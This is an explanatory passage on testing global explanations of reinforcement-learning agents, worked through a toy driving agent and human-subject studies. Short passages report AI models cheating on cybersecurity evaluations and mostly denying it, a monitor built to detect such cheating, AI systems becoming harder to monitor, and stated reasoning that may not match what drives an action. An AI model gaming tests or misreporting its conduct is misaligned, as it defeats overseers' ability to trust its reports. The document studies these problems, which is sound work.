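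For one clearly defined behavior, researchers can check an automated detector against known cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to find cheating in its test transcripts and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then used cases people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because some cheating may have gone undetected.

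### Why stated reasoning is uncertain evidence

Zhao and colleagues include the agents' reasoning in the text they analyze, which makes sense for describing how agents work and write. Treating that reasoning as the cause of an action is riskier, because the model generates both and the action may depend on something the reasoning doesn't mention.

Suppose a language model drives exactly like our driving agent and writes "I'm passing a slow car" before every lane change. In about 2% of its lane changes, there is fog but no slow car, so comparing the text with the scene exposes the error. In another 2%, there is both fog and a slow car. In these cases, the stated reason matches the scene but is still unfaithful, because the model would have changed lanes even without the slow car. A summary of a thousand such transcripts would report the same reason throughout, but this agreement is not evidence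 that the reason is right.

Models' descriptions of themselves can differ widely from their behavior. Zhao and colleagues compared their six traits with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a set of AISI cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

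These results are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own description of its policy. They are only indirect evidence about the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, because the models were answering a questionnaire or a question about past behavior.

An agent may also act without writing down any reasoning, and a summary built from stated reasons would then miss whatever determined the action. Oversight may be getting harder in general. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

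When the reasoning is visible, we can test it by editing it and letting the agent continue. If we replace "there is a slow car ahead" with "the road ahead is empty" and the agent still changes lane, the original statement probably wasn't necessary for the action. The result is less clear if the edited text contradicts the scene, because the agent may then ignore the text. We can avoid this problem by changing the scene itself and letting the agent write new reasoning. If we remove the slow car from a foggy scene and the agent still changes lane, its action didn't depend on the slow car, regardless of the reasoning it writes.

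## How readers overgeneralise from a sample

A reader can form a false idea of an agent's policy even if every explanation they read is true. A handful of examples covers only a small part of the agent's behavior, and readers fill in the rest themselves. For example, an engineer who reads correct explanations of ten clear-weather lane changes, each made to pass a slow car, will probably conclude that the driving agent changes lanes only for that reason, though none of the explanations rules out others.

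### From single loans to a whole model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people build a global account of a model from explanations of single decisions. The model was a loan classifier, not an agent. It used 100 decision trees and seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment.

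Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Colors showed each feature's Shapley value, which is how much it raised or lowered the predicted risk relative to an average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load 16 other loans, or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. They explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked overall, answered eight test questions and then saw their results. The online group also spent five minutes beforehand looking at predictions without explanations. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of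 the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact.

| Stage just completed | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight test questions asked for an applicant's predicted risk, with five ranges to choose from. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups did significantly better than chance, but only by about one question.

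Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrate their understanding of something complicated until they have to explain it or use what they know. In the online group, the average rating rose by 0.42 after the explanations, then fell to 0.69 below where it had started.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings in the moderated group but not in the online group, where people spent less time on it (6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9). Answering the test questions didn't significantly lower ratings in either group, but seeing the results significantly lowered them in both.

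The study doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody took the test without them. A self-rating also has no correct value, so part of the final drop may have been an overreaction. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they got five questions right, almost twice the group's average.

### How participants filled in the rest

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. They scanned the colors for patterns and often based their ideas on a few striking cases. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then loaded more loans and found an exception. Others remembered fragments such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered in those cases.

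Some readers assumed that effects were monotonic, so that each additional dependent would move the risk in the same direction. When they found a case that broke the pattern, they judged the model illogical. All six readers noticed that features interacted, but they often overestimated or underestimated how much. Some said it was hard to know when to generalize from an unusual case.

The same habits would mislead people about an agent. For example, the "exactly one" driver changes lane if there is a slow car ahead or the left lane is free, but not both. A slow car raises the probability of a lane change by 1/4 when the left lane is occupied, and lowers it by 1/4 when the left lane is free. Someone who sees only an explanation of the first case may assume that slow cars always raise the probability.

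The test scores are less likely to carry over to agents, because an agent's actions affect what it faces next, whereas each loan is a separate decision. This probably makes an agent's behavior harder to predict, although people can also watch it at work. The participants were mostly laypeople, and engineers may be more careful, but Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists took visual explanations at face value.

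### Questions an explanation cannot answer

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice when an explanation doesn't answer a question. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from a few health measurements. The model was a logistic regression for 101 of them and a decision tree for the other 99. All the explanations were exactly right about their models, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any errors.

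Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each one as true, false or "cannot infer". Each explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. One was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall. The chart doesn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk, so "cannot infer" was the correct answer to the statement that increasing someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk.

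| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The complete model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, but people were also especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. People who did well on the settled statements did no better on the open ones. For the bar chart and the complete model, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

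The low scores may partly reflect how people take tests. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to half the questions, but people chose it only 23% of the time, perhaps because they expected every question to have a definite answer. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, and some may have been harder than others.

Readers of an agent's importance chart could easily make the same mistake. A long bar for "slow car" doesn't show whether slow cars make a lane change more or less likely. The "exactly one" driver and the sensible driver have identical charts, and most readers would probably assume the chart described the sensible driver.

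### Predicting an agent after seeing explanations

Studies of agents also show that feeling informed is a poor sign of understanding. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people rated their understanding of the agent's goal almost the same after reading a sentence about its next action (3.50 out of 5) as after watching a video (3.56), but they identified the goal almost twice as often with the video. When they felt "very confident" after reading the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With HIGHLIGHTS, by contrast, people chose better without feeling more confident.

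Fluent text may make this problem worse. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people reported better understanding and more trust when a language model's explanation accompanied a visual one. Those who reported a larger rise in understanding also tended to report a larger rise in trust. If people only feel that they understand, the extra trust is unfounded.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends asking people to predict the agent's next action or identify its goal. Researchers must then compare the answers with what the agent actually does. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a decision tree distilled from a Pac-Man agent and scored their answers against the tree's output. This tests whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they can predict the agent it imitates.

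In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, first without an explanation and then with one. To produce each explanation, the researchers distilled the agent into a decision tree, took the path that led to the current action, and had a language model put it into words.

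With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations the language model wrote from a sample of recorded states and actions. This suggests that people predicted worse with the sample-based explanations than with none.

A separate check of the explanations suggests a reason. In some states, an agent that explores every room first takes the same action as one that clears rubble first. The language model's explanations tended to describe the agent in these states as clearing rubble, the expected strategy, much as the human readers relied on their expectations when information was missing. When the agent was actually exploring, explanations based on the tree identified its strategy in 18 of 20 such cases, and those based on recorded behavior in none of 20.

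People didn't significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the sample-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's current strategy but accepted it because it could be true of some other policy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also conclude that people can't reliably detect invented claims, but their evidence is weak. People's odds of reporting an invented claim were 1.6 times as high when there was one as when there wasn't, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 10.

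### Presenting an account so that readers generalize correctly

Whoever presents an account can reduce these errors in several ways, some with better evidence than others.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested whether readers overgeneralise from explanations of single credit decisions. The nine people they interviewed usually understood what an explanation showed, but often made up an answer when it didn't contain what they wanted to know. For example, some inferred a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct the mistake.

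The researchers then built a chatbot that explains why an explanation can't support the reader's conclusion and provides another that answers the reader's question. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) similarly proposes pairing explanations so that each covers what the other doesn't.

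This evidence supports correcting specific misreadings more than adding a general disclaimer. In 2024, Xuan and colleagues had already warned that a list of limitations may not be enough, since any explanation leaves out far more than a list could cover. For the driving agent, "these scenes are all from clear weather and don't show what the agent does in fog" is more useful than "this account may be incomplete".

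Stating how often each scene occurs is sensible, but these studies didn't test it. Methods that choose varied or important scenes distort frequencies by design. If one of five scenes shows the driving agent in fog, viewers may think it drives in fog 20% of the time, when the true figure is 1%. The loan study had a similar distortion. The model had misjudged half of the 16 loans in each table, although its accuracy on held-out data was 83%. A label such as "1 in 100 visited states" would prevent the mistake and take almost no effort to add.

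Showing exceptions beside the rules may help readers avoid overgeneralising, but the evidence is indirect. Some of Chromik's participants asked for examples that illustrate interactions between features. Boggess and colleagues found that people answered more prediction questions correctly when explanations separated conditions that are certain from those that are uncertain. They attribute the improvement to this separation, but their explanations also described how agents depend on each other, which the comparison explanations did not.

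Seeing an exception can help viewers correct an overgeneralisation, as an example in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) shows. A delivery robot loses 1 point per step and 3 points for crossing mud. In the first demonstration, it takes two extra steps to avoid mud. Viewers might conclude that it always avoids mud, but they have only seen that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. In the second, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, so the robot drives through it. Viewers can now tell that the penalty for mud is between the penalties for two and four steps.

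**We recommend that readers make predictions and see the answers before they rate their understanding.** Of the four recommendations, this one has the most direct support from studies of policies. Lee and colleagues showed people demonstrations of a robot's policy, then asked them to predict its route in a new situation. People who were wrong saw the right route, another demonstration and further questions. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward lost by following the predicted route instead of the robot's own. Their method reduced regret by 43% compared with a baseline, but this improvement came from the whole procedure, so we can't credit it to the predictions alone. The loan study also suggests that feedback matters, since taking the test didn't significantly lower people's ratings of their understanding but seeing the results did.

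It is less clear whether a more demanding exercise would help. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, divided 39 people into three groups that learned the policies of two simulated robots. One group predicted routes, a second also explained its reasoning, and a third explained and corrected wrong routes, which were common mistakes from an earlier study. Thirty returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

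The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between tests while the first group got worse, and the thesis's abstract presents this as a sign of better retention. But the groups did not differ significantly in correct routes ($p = 0.59$) or regret ($p = 0.23$). With only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Narayan estimates that each group would need at least 20 people, and perhaps 40.

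The written explanations were still informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mainly about the robot's rewards and costs. These people generally predicted its routes better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. Earlier work on policy summaries found that how people reason varies with the task. In a pilot, Narayan noticed that people often rated a question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, which is another reason to collect ratings only after people have seen where they were wrong.

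We could show readers a few clear-weather scenes of the driving agent, then ask what it will do in fog with no slow car ahead and a car in the left lane. Most people would probably say it will stay in its lane. We would then show them the foggy scene, in which it moves left into the other car, and tell them that fog occurs in 1% of visited states.

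## Testing a global account before relying on it

Asking people to predict the agent's actions shows how well they understand an account, but the account may still be wrong. Checking it requires comparing it with the agent. The table lists five tests that do this, each of which can refute a stronger claim than the previous test can.

| Test | Claim that a failure refutes |
|---|---|
| Predict actions in fresh episodes | The account predicts better than a trivial guess |
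| Measure fidelity by region | It holds throughout its scope |
| Let the account control the system | Its disagreements with the agent have no consequences |
| Change features in many states | The agent relies on the features it names and no others |
| Search for counterexamples | It has no exceptions |

The first two tests need only recordings, but the others need a simulator or direct access to the policy. All five require a predicted action for each state. If the account is a text or a set of scenes, a person or language model that has seen only the account can make the predictions.

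### Fidelity compared with a base rate

The test needs whole episodes that nobody used to build the account, not just fresh states from old ones.

The account "the driving agent changes lane if there is a slow car ahead and the left lane is free, and otherwise stays" has a fidelity of 99.25% in visited states. That sounds less impressive once we know that "it never changes lane" already scores 74.25%. If $F$ is the account's fidelity and $F_0$ is that of the trivial guess, the share of the possible improvement that the account achieves is

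$$\frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

or 97% here. For an agent that brakes in 1% of states, an account with 99% fidelity may achieve nothing, since "it never brakes" does equally well. If the agent always takes the same action, as one of the Atari networks tested by Qian and colleagues did, the formula divides by zero. That is reasonable, because there is nothing to predict.

Other guesses can be harder to beat. If an agent keeps each action for 20 steps on average, guessing that it will repeat its last action is right about 95% of the time. We can also ask someone who knows the task but has never seen the agent. For a driving agent, that person would probably say "it changes lane if there is a slow car ahead and the left lane is free", which is the account we are testing. The account's high fidelity is therefore no evidence that its writer learned anything about this particular agent. In *Objective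 Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers list ease of guessing as one drawback of testing people on an agent's next action.

Returns also need to be compared with a baseline. Kohler and colleagues rescale them so that a random agent scores 0 and the original policy scores 1. For example, the Pong networks described earlier averaged 16.4 points and random play averaged −20.7. A surrogate that averaged 0 points would have 0% of the networks' return but would score 0.56 on the rescaled measure.

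### Fidelity by region

An average can hide a region where the account is worse than useless.

| States | Share of visits | Fidelity of the account | Fidelity of the best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 99.25% | 74.25% |
| Clear | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| Fog | 1% | 25% | 100% |

In fog, someone who ignored the account and always guessed "change lane" would be right every time.

Regions should be conditions that users can recognize, such as weather or traffic, and should include those where a wrong prediction would do the most harm. Splitting the results by the account's prediction also helps. When this account predicts a lane change, it is always right, but when it predicts that the agent will stay, it is wrong 1% of the time, which matters to someone driving in the left lane.

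We should choose the regions before looking at the results. Suppose an account has a fidelity of 95% everywhere and we test it on 50 independent states in each of 20 regions. There is a 54% chance that at least one region will have a measured fidelity of 88% or less by luck. If we find a bad region by searching the results, we therefore need fresh episodes from it to confirm the problem. For rare regions such as fog, this usually means deliberately starting episodes there.

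### Letting the account control the system

The first two tests use states that the agent reached. If the account controls the system instead, its mistakes can build up. In the lunar lander game, one of the linear regressions that Qian and colleagues fitted earned −258% of its network's return because its small errors accumulated until the lander crashed.

Two policies can earn the same return and still behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a decision tree kept a simulated pole balanced for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as did the network it imitated. The network applied a smoothly varying force, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, which would wear out a real machine. Both earned the same return because the reward was one point for each step the pole stayed up, however it was balanced.

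Average returns can also hide variation between surrogates. The region-based surrogates that Deproost and colleagues made for a lunar lander had an average return nearly as high as the network's. But the standard deviation was 24.9 for the surrogates and 8.3 for the network, so a particular surrogate may be much worse than the average.

We should therefore compare the states that the two controllers reach as well as their returns. If $d_\pi(x)$ is the share of the policy's states that fall in region $x$, and $d_h(x)$ is the same share for the account $h$, one measure of the difference is

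$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \bigl|d_\pi(x) - d_h(x)\bigr|$$

which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two never visit the same region. Suppose we let the rule "never change lane" drive. It would get stuck behind slow cars, so there might be a slow car ahead in 90% of its states, compared with 50% of the agent's. With "slow car" and "no slow car" as the regions, the difference is 0.4.

An account also fails this test if it performs better than the agent. Suppose 1% of journeys are foggy throughout. The driving agent will move into an occupied lane in about ten of every 1,000 journeys, while a policy that follows the account never will. Someone who checked only for a drop in return would miss this difference.

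### Changing features in many states

An account that names the decisive features also implies that the other features don't matter. We can test both claims by switching one feature at a time in many states the agent has visited and checking whether the action changes exactly when the account predicts it will.

| Feature switched | Predicted share of states where the action changes | Actual share | Correct predictions |
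|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car | 50% | 49.5% | 99.5% |
| Left lane free | 50% | 49.5% | 99.5% |
| Fog | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The account passes tests of the features it names but badly fails the test of the one it omits. The features to test should therefore be drawn from all the policy's inputs, not from the account.

This test is also much faster than waiting for fog, which could take hundreds of ordinary journeys. Adding fog to a clear state changes the agent's action three times out of four, so testing five independent states has a 99.9% chance of exposing the problem. However, the test only works if someone includes fog in the list of features and the simulated fog affects the policy as real fog would.

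The results should also be split by region. Switching the slow car changes the action in half of the clear states but none of the foggy ones, so a test in clear weather alone would suggest that slow cars matter everywhere.

### Searching for counterexamples

A claim without exceptions calls for a deliberate search for one. If the account predicts action $h(s)$ in state $s$, we can look for the state in its scope that maximizes

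$$1 - \pi(s, h(s))$$

which is the probability that the policy does something else. If the policy always takes a single action, this is 0 or 1 and gives an optimizer nothing to follow. We can then use the network's scores for the actions and maximize the gap between the highest score and the score of the predicted action.

The search should stay within states that could really occur, and it can't show how common the exceptions are.

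In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) search for situations where an agent can be made to fail. They start from a CAPS policy graph and train two extra networks, one to estimate each action's future reward and the other its risk of breaking a safety rule. They record 500 episodes, find the states where the agent's chosen action has the highest estimated risk, and attack the agent there. In one experiment, with an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. They then repaired the agent without retraining it by adding a separate safe policy and a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

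Unlike methods that use the driving agent's own Q-values, the risk network learns from safety violations that actually happened, so it can flag the foggy states that the agent wrongly considers harmless. The recordings must include fog, but if fog affects 1% of episodes, 500 episodes have a 99% chance of including at least one with fog. The search finds the agent's failures, but a failure is a counterexample to an account only if the account predicts something else.

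A solver can sometimes check every state in the scope instead. For the driving agent, trying all eight combinations of the features is enough. The account is wrong in three of them, all foggy. Where a complete check is too slow, an optimizer can search for errors, but finding none is only weak evidence that the account is correct. To test the search, one can plant a known error in a copy of the account and see whether the search finds it.

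### When conditions change

These tests cover the conditions that someone thought to include. An early warning about other conditions came from language models. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to close brackets in the right order. The training examples had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers then simplified the part of the network that finds the matching open bracket, in three ways:

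- They kept only the few directions in which its internal numbers varied most.
- They sorted those numbers into clusters and replaced each with the center of its cluster.
- They made the network attend only to the single position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention.

On familiar bracket patterns, a simplified network that kept 4 of 32 directions made the same prediction as the full network almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the full network remained almost perfect but the simplified one often disagreed with it, so anyone who had studied the simplified version would have underestimated the full network. The third simplification matched the full network on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better and so made the network look more capable than it was.

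Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for tasks such as repeating a word from earlier in the code. In one case, a simplified network agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in another language. Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, so a change in conditions doesn't always matter. They suggest that simplification keeps the strongest features and drops weaker ones, which may be needed only in unfamiliar cases. In the driving example, fog is such a case.

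Later work shows that the problem goes beyond simplification. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. In the training data, two rules gave the same answer: "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "every bracket properly nested". All the networks were at least 99% accurate on such data. On strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree, some networks followed one rule and some the other. A few judged the new strings only by their first bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it would have failed on half of the invalid ones. Even a perfect score on familiar strings therefore doesn't show which rule a network will follow on unfamiliar ones.

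Networks with components that tracked badly nested brackets in familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones. But when the researchers disabled the networks' attention patterns, some networks followed the nesting rule more closely on new strings. The intervention's effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24, which is a good reason to repeat interventions in every region an account covers.

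*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports more hopeful results. It identifies the internal mechanism a language model uses to solve a familiar task, then predicts whether the model will answer an unfamiliar question correctly, based on whether it uses the same mechanism. Features that causally affected the answers predicted errors better than features that didn't. Still, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge for current methods.

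Evidence on agents is thinner. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) compared two ways of training robots to insert a peg and push a block using camera images: distilling an existing policy into a new network, and training the network directly. The two did about equally well in familiar conditions, but when conditions changed, the distilled networks lost about 42% of their success rate and the directly trained ones lost 14%. The distilled networks were not readable, and the study didn't measure how often they agreed with the existing policy. But it shows that a distilled copy that performs well in familiar conditions may not do so when conditions change.

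Some changes affect an account more than others. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies changes by the part of the system they affect. We can apply its categories to the driving agent.

| What changes | Example | Consequence for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | More journeys begin in fog | The rule is the same, but overall fidelity changes |
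| How the environment responds | Other cars brake harder | The rule is the same, but the agent visits different states |
| Observations | A dirty camera misreports fog | The rule may no longer match what is on the road |
| Rewards | The owner values speed more | Nothing changes unless the agent is still learning |
| How the policy runs | A smaller chip rounds the network's numbers | The rule itself may change |

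In the first two cases, results by region remain useful as long as the regions cover the new states. If the observations or the network change, we need to test the account again.

### When the measures disagree

A global account can have high fidelity but low return, or the reverse. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* describes a logistic regression that agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man network in 82.9% of states but performed poorly, and a decision tree that agreed with a RoadRunner network in only 54.7% of states but outperformed that network.

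An account with high fidelity but a poor return is usually wrong in a few states that matter a lot, or its small errors build up. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a similar problem outside reinforcement learning. It found surrogates that matched a neural network closely but predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogates had copied most of what the network did, but not what made it better than a simple model.

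An account can have low fidelity and still earn a good return for two reasons. It may choose different actions that have the same effect, which is plausible in a game with 18 joystick actions, or it may describe a different strategy that also works. To find out which, we can copy the simulator at each disagreement, take the policy's action in one copy and the account's in the other, and let the policy continue in both. If the same things happen in both copies, the disagreement is harmless. For example, an account that agrees with the policy in 55% of states and picks an equivalent action in another 30% has a fidelity of 85% for most practical purposes. If different things happen, the account is a poor description of the policy, however much reward it earns.

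Estimating how much each disagreement matters from the policy's Q-values takes less computation, but it works only where the Q-values are accurate. The driving agent's Q-values are inaccurate in fog.

We wouldn't combine the measures into a single score, because the right measure depends on the claim. Fidelity is the right measure for a claim about what the agent usually does. To test whether a tree can replace the network, we would measure the tree's return and accident rate. To test whether the agent ignores fog, we would add fog and see whether its behavior changes. One realistic counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the agent never moves into an occupied lane, even if the account's fidelity is 99.99%.

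### Proposed standards

Researchers have proposed several common standards but disagree about what to measure. *XRL-Bench* (2024) provides five measures of the fidelity and stability of explanations. It avoids human ratings partly because people tend to favor simple, persuasive explanations. Veronese and colleagues object that recent evaluation frameworks were mostly designed for attributions of one-off predictions, so they don't apply directly to policies in changing environments.

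Gyevnar and Towers also distrust ratings, but they want to test people on tasks with right answers. People could identify the agent's next action, its overall goal, its next sub-goal, or which change to the state would alter its action. Each task has its own problem. For example, there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, and an explanation that already includes the answer makes the test meaningless. Rachum and colleagues recommend such studies for comparing methods that explain the same measured behavior, and provide a driving simulator in which researchers can define such a behavior.

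*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a more practical test, EvalXRL, which would score an explanation method by how well it helps a coder diagnose and repair a faulty agent. A language model would act as the coder, which is much cheaper than hiring people. The proposal is at an early stage and leaves open whether results from a language model would be valid enough to be useful. We think the idea is promising because the faults are known, so the coder's diagnosis can be checked against them. The test would need a comparison in which the coder gets no explanation, since a good language model might find many bugs without one.

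### A report on the driving agent

Without an agreed standard, whoever tests an account should publish the separate results so that readers can judge the account for their own purposes. The report below is for the driving agent and assumes that fog lasts for whole journeys. Its figures are the averages such tests would give.

The overall fidelity is uncertain because only ten of the ordinary journeys had fog, so the true share of foggy journeys could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Checking all eight combinations is possible only because the agent is so simple. For a real agent, exceptions could still occur in up to about 0.3% of clear journeys even if none appeared in the 990 sampled.

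| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent changes lane if there is a slow car ahead and the left lane is free. Otherwise it stays. |
| Scope | Clear weather |
| State distribution | States the agent visits on the test roads, 1% of them foggy |
| Independent episodes | 1,000 ordinary journeys, 10 of them foggy, plus 300 started in fog. Each has 100 decisions, and none was used to write the claim. |
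| Fidelity overall | 99.25% (95% interval: 98.6% to 99.6%). "Never changes lane" scores 74.25%. |
| Fidelity by region | Clear: 100%. Fog: 25%, where "always changes lane" scores 100%. |
| Rule in control | In 1,000 matched journeys, the agent moved into an occupied lane in 10, all foggy. The rule never did. |
| Interventions | 500 clear states from different journeys. Switching the slow car or the free lane had the predicted effect every time. Adding fog changed the action in 375 states. |
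| Counterexample search | All eight combinations of features checked. The rule is wrong in three, all foggy. |
| Known exceptions | In fog, the agent always changes lane, even if the left lane is occupied. This happens in 0.5% of visited states. |
| Not tested | Faulty sensors, mist too light to count clearly as fog, a compressed version of the network, and why the agent changes lane in fog |
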